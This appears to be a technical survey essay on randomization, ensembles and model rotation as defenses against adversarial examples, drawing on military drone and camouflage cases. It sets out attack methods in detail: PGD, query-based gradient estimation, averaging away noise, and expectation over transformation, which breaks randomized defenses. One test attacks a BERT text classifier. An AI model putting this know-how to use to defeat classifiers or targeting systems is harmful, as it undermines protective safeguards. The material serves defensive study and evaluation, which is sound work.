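# Randomized, ensembled and diversified classifiers as defenses against adversaries who learn a fixed model

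## Why a fixed classifier can be learned and what changing it is meant to achieve

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a set of classes. For example, it might label a camera frame or a radar return as a tank, a truck or nothing of interest. Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the network labels a collection of examples correctly. After training, the parameters stay fixed, so the same input always gets the same answer. Testers depend on this consistency, and so does an adversary, who can work out how the classifier decides, prepare an input that it gets wrong, and keep using the same trick for as long as the classifier stays in service.

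Several defenses try to undermine that preparation. A defender can choose among models at random, combine their outputs, give them input from different kinds of sensor, or replace the model before the adversary can use what it has learned. Armed forces have a particular interest in these defenses. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) explain in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* that military systems increasingly use neural networks to search camera streams for targets, because the work is tedious and human operators are few.

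### Classifiers and adversarial examples

We can think of an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel. A classifier divides this space into regions, one for each class, separated by its decision boundary. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a classifier get it wrong, which moves the point across the boundary. The alteration can be physical. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Lohn, Khan and colleagues, cites a 3D-printed turtle whose surface pattern made a computer vision program misclassify it.

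In research, the alteration is more often digital and small. Experimenters set a limit, written ε, on how much any pixel may change. A common choice for small test images is 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right after an attacker alters them within such a limit. The figure means little unless the attack is named, because a weak attack makes any model look more robust than it is.

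The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at or near the original image and repeats one step many times:

x_next = Π[ x_now + α · sign(∇L(x_now)) ]

Here L is the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is and which training reduces. Its gradient ∇L gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that would increase the loss. The attacker moves every pixel by a small amount α in that direction, and the projection Π brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten classes. It classified 88% of the clean test images correctly, but none after 100 steps of PGD.

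Adversarial training, the best-known remedy, trains the model on attacked images to move the decision boundary so that they fall on the correct side. In the same experiments, it raised robust accuracy from zero to 42% but lowered clean accuracy to 83%. The gain in robustness is large, but the result is still a fixed classifier, and the 42% was measured by running PGD afresh against the new network.

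PGD needs the model's gradient, which the attacker can compute only with the model's parameters. An attack made with full knowledge of the model is a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the adversary has only the model's outputs, or only substitute models of its own. An adversary with only substitutes relies on transfer, which is when an attack built on one model also works against another.

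How well an attack transfers from one model to another depends heavily on how alike the two are. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks across 181 image models. On CIFAR-10, attacks built on ordinary networks raised the average error of other ordinary networks from 6% to 77%, but raised that of networks hardened with published defenses only from 12.3% to 14.8%. Attacks built on hardened networks raised the error of hardened networks to around 20%, but were far less effective against ordinary networks than attacks built on ordinary ones. An adversary who never sees the model therefore still gains something by correctly guessing whether it is hardened.

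### How an enemy can learn a fielded model

The most direct way to learn a fixed classifier is to capture a device that runs it. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports on a Russian drone that struck the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. Human operators had sent it toward a gas station, and an onboard Nvidia minicomputer then chose the exact target. Some drones of this kind failed to explode and came down intact. Ukrainian officials said the computer had no encryption, so investigators could see the terrain images the drone steered by and code that showed what it had learned to recognize and attack, such as propane tanks. A list of targets is not enough for a working attack. But a weapon that flies into enemy territory also carries its network's parameters, and anyone who recovers them in readable form can run PGD against the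 network for as long as they like.

Van Lier and his coauthors at the Dutch research organization TNO list other ways an attacker could gain white-box access: an insider in a joint project, interception while partners train a model together over a network, cyber theft, and reverse engineering of hardware. They consider a successful white-box attack on a military system generally improbable, because encryption, access controls and guards protect such systems, but they say the consequences could be severe. Their estimate probably suits a detector inside a guarded vehicle better than one in an expendable drone whose computer costs a few hundred dollars.

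An enemy can also learn by watching what a weapon strikes and what it passes over. In June 2026 Russian military trucks appeared in zebra stripes, an attempt to confuse the image recognition in Ukrainian drones. Painting the stripes requires a guess about a model's training data but no access to the model. In the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas said that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer look like the images the classifier learned from. Russia tried something similar in 2023 by laying tires on parked bombers. A senior US military technologist later confirmed that the purpose was to confuse missile seekers that match images, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*.

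It is hard to know how much an enemy learns this way. An analyst points out in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026) that whether the stripes work depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms and on how the drone combines ordinary and thermal cameras. The Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) notes that human operators still fly most of these drones remotely. A truck may therefore have survived because of the paint, the pilot or the weather. An enemy can learn from such observations that a broad trick is worth repeating, but would struggle to locate a decision boundary from them.

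Substitute models offer more precision. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a study of model stealing, sorts what an attacker may know into three assets, which are the target's training data, its outputs and its architecture (the layout of the network). Outputs can be bare labels or can include confidence scores and explanations, which reveal more. A battlefield enemy will seldom see confidence scores, but it may well have a good idea of which public model the target was built from, because developers commonly adapt public models. Van Lier and his coauthors, for example, built their detector of military vehicles by starting with YOLOv3, a public design, and public parameters, then training it further. An enemy who starts from the same model has a substitute that resembles the target before observing the target at all.

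Research on camouflage suggests that a rough substitute for the target model can be good enough. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes vehicle patterns designed on two detectors and tested on others, where the standard detection score fell by at least 47.1%. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tested patterns of irregular polygons across several versions of the YOLO family and reports a smaller mean relative drop of about 0.37. In radar, the attacker in *SAIPAS* (2025) places metal reflectors on and around a target. As is usual in this research, the attacker first has full knowledge of the recognition model, and a later test drops that assumption to see whether the attack transfers.

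This evidence does not establish how vulnerable a real weapon is. In 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, observed that most demonstrations had taken place in the laboratory, where researchers control the data and can see inside the model. In describing SABER, its program for testing military AI by attacking it, DARPA adds that nobody has practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings and that the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown".

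### Why one success can serve many times

A fixed model is attractive to attack because an attacker who finds a weakness once can keep exploiting it. In the TNO experiments, researchers made faint patterns, each of which caused their detector to miss vehicles when laid over a video frame. They scored the detector by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding the objects without raising false alarms. A pattern optimized only on vehicles 1,500 meters away lowered the average score at seven other distances from 0.55 to 0.07. Another, optimized on one infantry fighting vehicle and one civilian SUV, lowered the score on seven other vehicle types from 0.62 to 0.02. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, so the patterns were exploiting something particular to the detector.

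In these tests, the researchers inserted the pattern into the digital image, and an enemy would need access to the camera or its output to do the same. Painting a working pattern on a truck is harder. A defender should still worry that the same pattern can be reused across distances and vehicles, especially because every drone in a production run may carry an identical network.

A defender who changes the model hopes that attacks prepared for the old one will lose much of their value, and the same experiments show this effect. The team had trained a separate detector for each kind of imagery. When they applied the pattern made for daytime infrared to the visible-light detector, the score fell by only 29% on average.

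Humphreys said the same effect gives any particular paint job a "brief shelf life", because the drone's developers can retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of striped trucks. The Russians can then change the paint, which restarts the cycle.

### Voting, drawing and replacing

"Using several models" can refer to at least three arrangements that fail under different conditions, though people often treat them as one defense.

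In a voting ensemble, every model processes each input, and a fixed rule, such as a majority vote, combines their outputs. A randomized ensemble picks one model at random for each decision and uses only that model's output. Model rotation uses one model at a time and replaces it on a schedule or after a set amount of use.

If an altered image fools exactly one of three models, a majority vote still classifies it correctly, while a system that picks one of the three at random with equal probability gets it wrong a third of the time. If the image fools two of the three, the vote is always wrong, but the random pick is still right a third of the time. As Pinot and colleagues explain, once a majority agrees, the other votes have no effect on the result, whereas under random selection each model always contributes in proportion to its probability.

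Because the vote has no randomness, the ensemble always gives the same answer to the same input and amounts to one larger classifier with a fixed decision boundary. Voting makes it harder to find an image that fools the majority, but an adversary can still search for one with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed against the particular defense, and can reuse any image that works.

Rotation changes the model, but slowly. If the defender changes it every Monday, an attack that works on Tuesday will keep working through Sunday. The effectiveness of rotation depends on how long the adversary takes to learn a model compared with how long the model stays in service, and on whether the next model has the same weakness. Rotation and drawing can overlap, since a defender who picks each week's model at random from a secret stock is also drawing, but once a week.

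### What the adversary knows when it moves

Any estimate of how much randomness helps the defender depends on what the attacker can see before attacking. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other responds. Fenaux and colleagues point out that white-box attacks and black-box attacks that query the model both have this form, because the defender trains and deploys the model before the attacker reacts. An attacker who has only substitute models must choose without seeing the defender's choice, as if both moved at once.

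A mixed strategy picks among options at random with chosen probabilities, and the draw is the option it picks. A cautious defender assumes that the adversary knows the probabilities, since they are part of the design and designs leak, and tries to keep only the draw secret. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) examines this distinction for a defender with limited resources who must decide which links of a network to monitor. In one version of the game, the attacker sees which links the defender is watching. In the other, the defender draws a complete monitoring plan before each encounter, and the attacker knows the probability of each plan but not which one was drawn.

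For classifiers the distinction comes down to the order of two operations. Write μ for the probabilities over models θ, (x, y) for an image and its true class, x′ for an altered image within the allowed limit, and ℓ for a loss that equals 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, define the risk under attack as

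average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ of ( average over θ drawn from μ of ℓ(θ, x′, y) ) ]

The maximum is outside the average over models because the attacker must choose one altered image, x′, that does as well as possible on average across all the models that might be drawn. If the attacker could see which model was drawn, the maximum would move inside the average. The attacker would then find the best x′ for each model θ separately, and the defender would do no better, and usually worse.

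The defense can therefore still work after an enemy captures a weapon. An enemy who recovers a drone carrying ten networks learns all ten, and perhaps the probability of each being used, but not which one the next drone will use, provided the random numbers are fresh and unpredictable. If the random number generator started from the same value in every drone, the enemy could predict the choice.

### A game with two models

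To illustrate the possible gain, suppose a defender has two models, A and B, and the adversary has two attacks, a and b. The table gives the share of attempts in which each attack succeeds. It also includes a third attack, c, which is used later.

| | Model A | Model B | Even mix of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack a | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Attack b | 30% | 80% | 55% |
| Attack c | 70% | 70% | 70% |

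If we ignore attack c for now, a defender who uses only A will face attack a, which succeeds 90% of the time. A defender who uses only B will face attack b, which succeeds 80% of the time, so B is the best single model. If the defender instead tosses a fair coin before each decision to choose between A and B, attack a succeeds 55% of the time (the average of 90% and 20%), and so does attack b (the average of 30% and 80%). An adversary who knows the defender is choosing this way still can't do better than 55%.

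The benefit of randomizing depends on the probabilities. If the defender draws A with probability p, attack a succeeds 20 + 70p percent of the time and attack b succeeds 80 − 50p percent of the time. The adversary picks the attack with the higher success rate, so the defender does best by making the two rates equal, which happens at p = 0.5. At p = 0.7, the adversary would choose attack a and succeed 69% of the time.

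Keeping the draw secret matters even more. An adversary who can see which model is about to answer will send a against A and b against B, for an average of 85%. In this game, randomizing when the draw leaks is therefore worse for the defender than openly using B alone.

If the adversary also has attack c, which fools each model 70% of the time, the defender concedes at least 70% whatever the value of p. Any p from 0.2 to about 0.71 keeps the figure at 70%, because in that range neither a nor b succeeds more often than c. B alone would still concede 80%, so the benefit of mixing falls from 25 points to 10. If c fooled each model 80% of the time, mixing would have no benefit. Randomness protects the defender only against attacks that work on one model and not on the other, so the gain depends on the models not sharing weaknesses.

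Meunier and colleagues give an example that shows both effects. Inputs lie on a line. Half of them are at 0 and belong to the class "minus"; a quarter are at −1 and a quarter at +1, and these belong to "plus". The attacker can move any input by up to 1. The first model answers "plus" only to the left of −1/2, the second only to the right of +1/2. Against either model alone, the attacker can make every answer wrong. If a fair coin toss picks the model, the attacker must choose whether to push the inputs at 0 left or right, and each direction fools only one model, so the attack succeeds half the time. The attacker can still move the inputs at −1 and +1 to 0, where both models answer "minus", so that attack always succeeds. The total risk therefore falls from 1 to 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 = 3/4, and all of the improvement comes from the inputs at 0, where the attacker has to choose which model to fool.

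Randomizing can gain much less in a game built from measured error rates than in an invented one. Fenaux and colleagues let a defender choose between ordinary and hardened networks on ImageNet, a large photograph benchmark, while the attacker chose which kind to use as a substitute. Against one of the stronger transfer attacks, always using a hardened network limited the error to 36.41%. The best mix, which used an ordinary network 21.53% of the time, limited it to 36.07%, a gain of 0.34 percentage points. Fenaux and colleagues present this difference as what a defender loses by being transparent, because the transparent defender in their game must commit to one kind of network. But a defender who published the probabilities and hid only which network was drawn would keep the whole gain, since the mix already allows for the attacker's best reply.

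The gain was so small mainly because the networks were unequal in strength, and shared weaknesses had little to do with it. Ordinary networks did better than hardened ones against only one of the attacker's two options, by about a point and a half, and did worse against the other by 28 points. A mix needs defenses of comparable strength as well as different weaknesses. Over nine attacks and two benchmarks, mixing never gained more than 1.04 points, and in seven of the eighteen cases it gained nothing. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that mixing more dissimilar defenses would help much more, but they did not test this.

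## Random answers against an adversary who can only query

Researchers working on spam filtering proposed hiding a classifier behind a random choice years before deep neural networks became common. In that setting, a sender can rewrite a message until it gets through. Later work used randomness against a more methodical adversary, who sends a classifier thousands of slightly different inputs and works out its decision boundary from the answers.

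### A spam filter that hides its weights

In 2008, Biggio, Fumera and Roli proposed in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation* that a spam filter pick its decision rule at random from a set that the spammer may know in full. They used SpamAssassin, an open-source filter that runs 619 tests on each e-mail and adds up the scores. Changing the weights of the tests produces a different filter. They trained 100 sets of weights, each on a random sample of 1,000 e-mails, and gave every set the same chance of being used.

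The spammer knows the score from every test, all 100 sets of weights and that each set is equally likely, but not which set the filter has drawn. Each spam message that gets through earns the spammer 5 units. Editing a message costs more the further it lowers the scores, and the spammer edits only when the expected gain exceeds the cost.

A small example in the paper shows why hiding the draw helps. One of two equally likely filters is in use, and a spammer earns 5 if a message gets through. One edit costs 3 and gets the message past the first filter only, while another costs 6 and gets it past both. A spammer who knows that the first filter is in use spends 3 to earn 5. A spammer who knows only the odds expects 0.5 × 5 − 3 = −0.5 from the first edit and 5 − 6 = −1 from the second, so the best choice is to leave the message unchanged. If the first filter is in use, it then catches a message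 that the first edit would have gotten through.

The researchers then tested the 100 filters on 55,419 e-mails. On average, the filters missed 0.97% of spam when the spammer changed nothing, 19.55% when the spammer knew the weights in use, and 11.21% when the spammer knew only the distribution they were drawn from. Hiding the weights therefore prevented about 45% of the increase in missed spam. The filters wrongly flagged 0.69% of legitimate mail in every case, because the spammer does not alter it.

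Biggio and colleagues did not rewrite real e-mails for this experiment. They assumed that the spammer could lower the score of any test at will, which favors the spammer. But the benefit also depends on edits taking considerable effort. If they took none, the spammer in the example would always choose the edit that beats both filters. Physical camouflage takes material and labor and reduces mobility, so this part of the argument applies better to vehicles than to digital images.

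The spammer in this model also moves only once and gets no feedback. With feedback, a spammer could use a month of verdicts to infer secret weights that the filter kept fixed for that month. If the filter drew new weights for every message, the spammer could learn only the filter's average behavior.

### What an observer can learn from random verdicts

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, assumed that the attacker can query the classifier as many times as it wants. They first proved that a fixed classifier is unlikely to stay secret. If the defender has an efficient algorithm for learning to separate good inputs from bad, the attacker can run the same algorithm on the classifier's answers and copy the classifier as closely as it wants.

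A defender who picks between two classifiers afresh for each input prevents a perfect copy. The attacker's best copy will still be wrong on a share of inputs equal to

Δ · min(p, 1 − p)

where Δ is the share of inputs on which the two classifiers disagree and p is the probability of using the first. An even coin toss makes this error as large as possible. Two accurate classifiers cannot disagree often, however, because at least one of them must be wrong whenever they do. If each is wrong on 3% of inputs, they disagree on at most 6%, and the attacker's copy is wrong on at most 3%. In experiments with spam filters trained on e-mails from the company Enron, the benefit of randomizing faded as the training data grew, because the two filters became more alike.

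Vorobeychik and Li also worked out when the defender should randomize. They assume that an input crafted to beat one of the two classifiers in a targeted attack also beats the other with probability 1 − Δ. The defender then does best to pick each classifier with equal probability, regardless of which is more accurate, and the attack succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2, or 97% when Δ is 6%. Against indiscriminate attacks, which tamper with a broad class of inputs, the defender usually does best to use only the more accurate classifier.

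The 97% is probably too pessimistic for neural networks, because it measures disagreement on ordinary inputs, and models that usually agree on those can disagree on most of the images an attacker has prepared. The error rates that Fenaux and colleagues measured on clean CIFAR-10 images imply that ordinary and hardened networks disagreed on at most about 18% of those images on average. Yet attacks that fooled ordinary networks most of the time had little effect on hardened ones.

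Other game-theoretic models from the period also supported randomizing. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý, 2014) analyzed a network intrusion detector that varies its alarm threshold at random, and found that this forces a rational attacker into less efficient attacks. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Biggio, Pillai and Roli, 2017) let both sides randomize, since malware authors already use random strings to disguise their code. The resulting classifiers balanced detection and false alarms better than earlier secure classifiers on handwritten digits, spam and malware, even against attacks they were not designed for.

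### How a query attack finds its way

The attacker in the 2014 model learns from ordinary inputs. A query attack is more efficient because the attacker designs each input to be informative. Many online classifiers return a score for each class, and the attacker tracks the margin between the top two. When the margin reaches zero, the classifier is about to change its answer.

The simplest version is a random search, which Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, set out step by step. The attacker makes a small change to the image, asks for the new scores, keeps the change if the margin has shrunk and discards it otherwise. It repeats this until the label changes or its queries run out. Other attacks estimate the gradient that PGD would read from the model's parameters. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*,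 give the usual formula:

estimated gradient = average over i of [ (f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)) / μ ] · uᵢ

Here f is the margin, each uᵢ is a random direction and μ is a small step. Directions that change the margin more get larger weights, so the average points roughly along the true gradient.

These attacks can succeed with very few queries. In *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026), a random search called the Square attack fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on every image, using an average of 115 queries.

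### The price of averaging out noise

Both kinds of attack depend on small differences between answers, and random noise can hide them. Suppose an image has a margin of 0.30 and a trial change would lower it to 0.29. If the classifier adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every margin it reports, the difference between two reports has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or about 0.07, which is seven times the change the attacker is looking for. With normally distributed noise, only 56% of the attacker's judgments about whether the change helped would be correct.

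The attacker can repeat each query and average the answers. The standard error of an average of n answers is 0.05/√n, so reducing it to 0.005 takes (0.05/0.005)² = 100 queries for each point. With 100 answers for each of the two images, the attacker would judge the change correctly 92% of the time. An attack that needed 115 queries without the noise would need 11,500 if it averaged this way at every point. Each further halving of the error would quadruple the number of queries.

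An attacker can often use fewer queries than this. If a larger change moves the margin by 0.1, the attacker can detect the effect despite the same noise 92% of the time with a single query per image. The noise also causes errors on honest inputs. If the true margin is 0.05, the noise reverses the classifier's decision about 16% of the time.

Noise therefore makes the attack more expensive without making it impossible, and its value depends on whether anything limits the number of queries.

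### AdvFooler and a tenfold budget

*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested this trade-off on text. A typical attack on a text classifier removes or masks one word at a time to find the words that most affect the classification, then replaces those words with synonyms. The paper's defense, AdvFooler, adds random noise to the network's internal values each time it processes a text, which scrambles the ranking of the words. In one news item the most important word was "Airlines", but with the noise the attacker would have picked "Yesterday". The noise was set so that accuracy on unaltered text fell by at most about one percentage point.

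The table shows the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model, under an attack called TextBugger. BERT classifies news articles into four topics and film reviews as positive or negative. In the last two rows, the attacker averages the answers to repeated queries.

| | News articles | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 35.2% | 9.2% |
| AdvFooler, standard attack | 50.1% | 42.4% |
| AdvFooler, averaging, same query budget | 72.2% | 59.5% |
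| AdvFooler, averaging, ten times the budget | 40.5% | 38.6% |

With the same query budget, averaging hurt the attacker. It used so many queries on repetition that it ran out before finding enough synonyms, and the classifier's accuracy rose. With ten times the budget, the attacker removed about two thirds of the defense's benefit on news articles but only about a tenth on film reviews, possibly because the reviews are longer and have more words to rank.

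Hoang and colleagues conclude that averaging is of limited practical use against AdvFooler. That conclusion is reasonable for an online service that can count queries and charge for them or block the sender. They acknowledge that the noise leaves the expected importance of each word roughly unchanged, so an attacker with enough queries can recover the original ranking of the words.

### Tests on images and network traffic

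Dashtbani and colleagues compared several randomized defenses on CIFAR-10 against the Square attack, which averaged 1, 5 or 10 answers at each point. The attack always had 1,000 steps, so more averaging also meant more queries. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Defense | 1 answer | 5 answers | 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise on the input | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
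| Noise on the output | 56.5% | 66.4% | 69.9% |
| Noise inside the network | 58.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% |
| Random scaling, factor 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% |
| Random scaling, factor 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% |

Ten answers per point removed most of the protection from input noise. Random scaling, which Dashtbani and colleagues propose, held up better. It multiplies the network's raw scores by a random factor before converting them to probabilities, which changes the reported confidence but never the label. But averages of 100 answers still closely followed the true values in their plots.

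Random scaling probably works so well because it removes most of the information in the scores. A factor of m raises the odds between two classes to the power m. If two classes score 60 and 40 percent, a factor of 10 changes the scores to 98 and 2, and a factor of 100 changes them to almost exactly 100 and 0. When the factor can be anything up to 1,000, about nine answers in ten are nearly certain, and the attacker learns little beyond the label. A system that returns only labels already has most of this protection.

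An attacker can also work from labels alone, though this takes thousands of queries instead of dozens, according to Dashtbani and colleagues. Random scaling has no effect on such an attack, but noise that sometimes changes the label can make the attacker mistake a chance error for a real success. In a label-only test by Hoang and colleagues, AdvFooler raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 58.3% to as much as 85.7%.

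Some defenders mislead the attacker without using randomness. A defense from 2022 called AAA distorts the reported margin by a fixed rule, so that over part of its range the margin appears to rise when it is falling. Fu and colleagues lowered AAA's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5% by reversing the direction of the search whenever it stalled. A similar attack by Dashtbani and colleagues raised the success rate from 46% to 81%. Javeri and colleagues still prefer a fixed rule, because a determined attacker can average away noise but not a fixed distortion. Their rule chooses false scores that steer the estimated gradient away from the true one. However, an attacker who works out a fixed rule can exploit it every time.

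Network intrusion detection is closer to a military setting, because the attacker sees no scores and must avoid raising an alarm. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, consider an attacker who injects slightly altered traffic and watches for a block or for indirect signs such as a slower response. Their defense monitors the same signs. When these shift suddenly, it adds random noise before classification, with the most noise going to the traffic measurements furthest from normal. Ennaji and colleagues report that this disrupts the attacker's learning without harming detection. The noise averages to zero, so an attacker could in principle cancel it out by repeating probes, but every repetition risks discovery.

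### Attackers who do not need the defender's answers

An attacker with a substitute model can prepare its input in private and send it once, so noise in the target's answers cannot disturb the preparation. Hoang and colleagues came close to testing this when they let an attacker work on a noise-free copy of their news classifier and then submitted the resulting inputs to the noisy version, AdvFooler. The classifier's accuracy was 48.3%, compared with 60.8% when the attacker worked on the noisy version and 37.7% with no defense. Because this attacker had an exact copy of the underlying network, the test shows what an attacker with a very good substitute could do.

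Tuning a network to resist query attacks can make transfer attacks easier. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves a network's parameters. Lower rates improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%, while higher rates improved robustness to query attacks by up to 28%. Higher rates produce smoother networks, whose answers change more gradually with the input. A query attack must alter the input more to fool a smooth network, but substitutes are usually smooth too, so attacks built on substitutes transfer more easily to a smooth network. Some settings improved both kinds of robustness, but a defender who expects few queries should prioritize robustness to transfer attacks.

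Capturing the device removes the query limit. An enemy who recovers a working drone whose computer classifies 30 images a second could test 1,000 altered images 100 times each in less than an hour, without the defender seeing the queries. If the enemy can also read the parameters, they can switch off the noise or make a white-box attack on the classifier's average behavior.

An enemy who only sees the weapon in action can observe whether a drone struck but not the classifier's score, and cannot show the drone the same scene twice. Suppose drones strike trucks with one paint pattern 50% of the time and trucks with another 60% of the time. The enemy would need to watch about 200 encounters with each pattern before the difference reached two standard errors, even if weather and human pilots had no influence. Because this enemy already learns so slowly, adding noise to the classifier would do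 little to slow it further.

Neither the 2014 game's assumption of unlimited verdicts nor a budget of thousands of queries fits this adversary. The 2008 spam study comes closer, because its adversary must commit to one alteration without knowing the random draw or getting any feedback.

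## Random changes to the input and attacks on the average

Noise in a classifier's answers slows down an adversary who can only send queries. Some researchers have made the stronger claim that randomness can also stop an adversary who has the network and all its parameters. They change every image at random before it reaches the network. PGD follows a gradient that depends on the random change, and the attacker cannot know which change the defender will draw.

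Two defenses that randomly change the input looked very strong in their designers' tests. Random resizing and padding lost all its apparent robustness when other researchers attacked the average over the random changes instead of preparing for particular ones. The original tests of the Barrage of Random Transforms already included an attack on the average, but that attack used poorly estimated gradients. When other researchers rebuilt the Barrage and used better gradients, its accuracy under attack fell by about half.

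### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, put two random steps in front of networks trained on ImageNet. The first enlarges the image from 299 pixels square to a random size of up to 330. The second places the result at a random position in a frame 331 pixels square and fills the rest with zeros. An image of side r fits in (332 − r)² positions, for a total of 12,528 patterns across the 32 possible sizes. The network needs no retraining. With the defense, the Inception-v3 network correctly classified 97.3% of clean images in a test set containing only images it classified correctly without the defense.

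Xie and colleagues then let attackers prepare for the network alone, for one fixed pattern, or for 21 fixed patterns at once. The table gives the accuracy of the defended Inception-v3. The one-step attack changes the brightness of every pixel by 10 levels in the direction of the gradient. The many-step attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change that fools the network.

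| Attacker prepares for | One-step attack | Many-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| The network alone | 52.4% | 96.9% |
| One fixed pattern | 51.8% | 97.4% |
| 21 fixed patterns | 32.8% | 62.9% |

Without the random steps, the many-step attack fooled the network on every image. The rise in accuracy from 0% to 97% is probably due in large part to the type of attack. An image changed only as much as needed to fool the network lies just across the decision boundary, so almost any disturbance can push it back. In one test, enlarging the image by a single pixel restored accuracy to 97.8%.

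In a public contest at the NIPS 2017 machine learning conference, the team combined the defense with an adversarially trained network. The combination classified 92.4% of attacked images correctly and came second among 107 entries, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) also records. The adversarially trained network alone scored 77.3% and came 56th. But every entry faced images from the same pool of 156 attacks, so the contest measured resistance to general-purpose attacks and not to attacks adapted to this defense. Xie and colleagues considered an attacker who prepares for all 12,528 patterns, but dismissed the idea as "computationally impossible".

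### How to attack an average

The attacker does not have to work through every pattern. Expectation over transformation (EOT) samples a few of them at a time. Write t for a random transformation and f for the network; y is again the true class and L the loss. The attacker wants an altered image x′, within the allowed limit, that makes the average loss as large as possible:

J(x′) = average over t of L(f(t(x′)), y)

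The attack repeats four steps:

1. Draw m transformations t₁, …, tₘ with the same probabilities that the defender uses.
2. For each one, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of x′, working back through the network and then through the transformation.
3. Average the m gradients.
4. Take one PGD step along the averaged gradient.

In the notation used earlier for PGD, one round is:

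x_next = Π[ x_now + α · sign( (1/m) · Σᵢ ∇L(f(tᵢ(x_now)), y) ) ]

Step 3 works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. With 12,528 equally likely patterns, J is the sum of 12,528 losses divided by 12,528, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients divided by 12,528. The same rule holds for continuous choices, such as a random angle, if the loss is reasonably smooth. In both cases, the defender's probabilities must not depend on the image. If they did, altering the image would also change the probabilities, and the gradient would need an extra term.

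The average of m sampled gradients is therefore correct on average, and its random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, as it did for repeated queries. The total number of patterns hardly matters, just as a poll of 1,000 people works about as well in a large country as in a small one. So 12,528 patterns are not too many to attack.

Suppose the gradient for one pixel has a part equal to 1 that all patterns share, plus a part that varies from pattern to pattern with a standard deviation of 3. If the varying part is normally distributed, a gradient from one draw has the right sign 63% of the time. An average over 30 draws has the right sign 97% of the time, because the varying part mostly cancels out. Over many steps, the attack builds up changes that harm the network under most patterns.

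If the loss were 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, J would be the share of draws on which the classifier gets the image wrong, including draws the attacker never sampled. Attackers use a smoother loss because a loss that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient. A high average loss usually means the classifier is wrong on most draws, although a few draws with very high loss could also raise the average.

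Expectation over transformation (EOT) can find an image that fools the classifier on nearly every random draw only if such an image exists. One is likely to exist for random resizing and padding, because the same network receives nearly the same picture under all 12,528 patterns.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used EOT against the defended Inception-v3. They allowed changes of about 8 brightness steps, slightly less than in the table above, and counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong on all ten of ten draws. An image that fools the network on 90% of draws would pass that test only 35% of the time. The lowest accuracy Xie and colleagues had measured for this network was 32.8%, but the new attack still reduced it to 0.0%. It also made the network choose a particular wrong class every time. Athalye and colleagues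 explain that the earlier attack had overfitted to its 21 patterns, which stayed fixed throughout.

EOT began as a way to make physical adversarial examples, and the 3D-printed turtle in the RAND study is its best-known product. A camera sees a physical object from many distances and angles and in different light, so a pattern on its surface has to work on average across these conditions. A camouflage pattern that does so will probably also work when the image is enlarged by at most 10%. Random resizing would therefore add little protection for a weapon's camera.

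### Gradient masking

Random resizing and padding made the gradient harder to use without removing the adversarial examples, an effect researchers call gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses whose designers claimed robustness to white-box attacks, all from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the team's new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

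One of the six defenses switches off some of the network's neurons at random. Its designers had tested it only against an attack that takes a single step along the gradient from one random draw. When Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step, accuracy fell to 0%.

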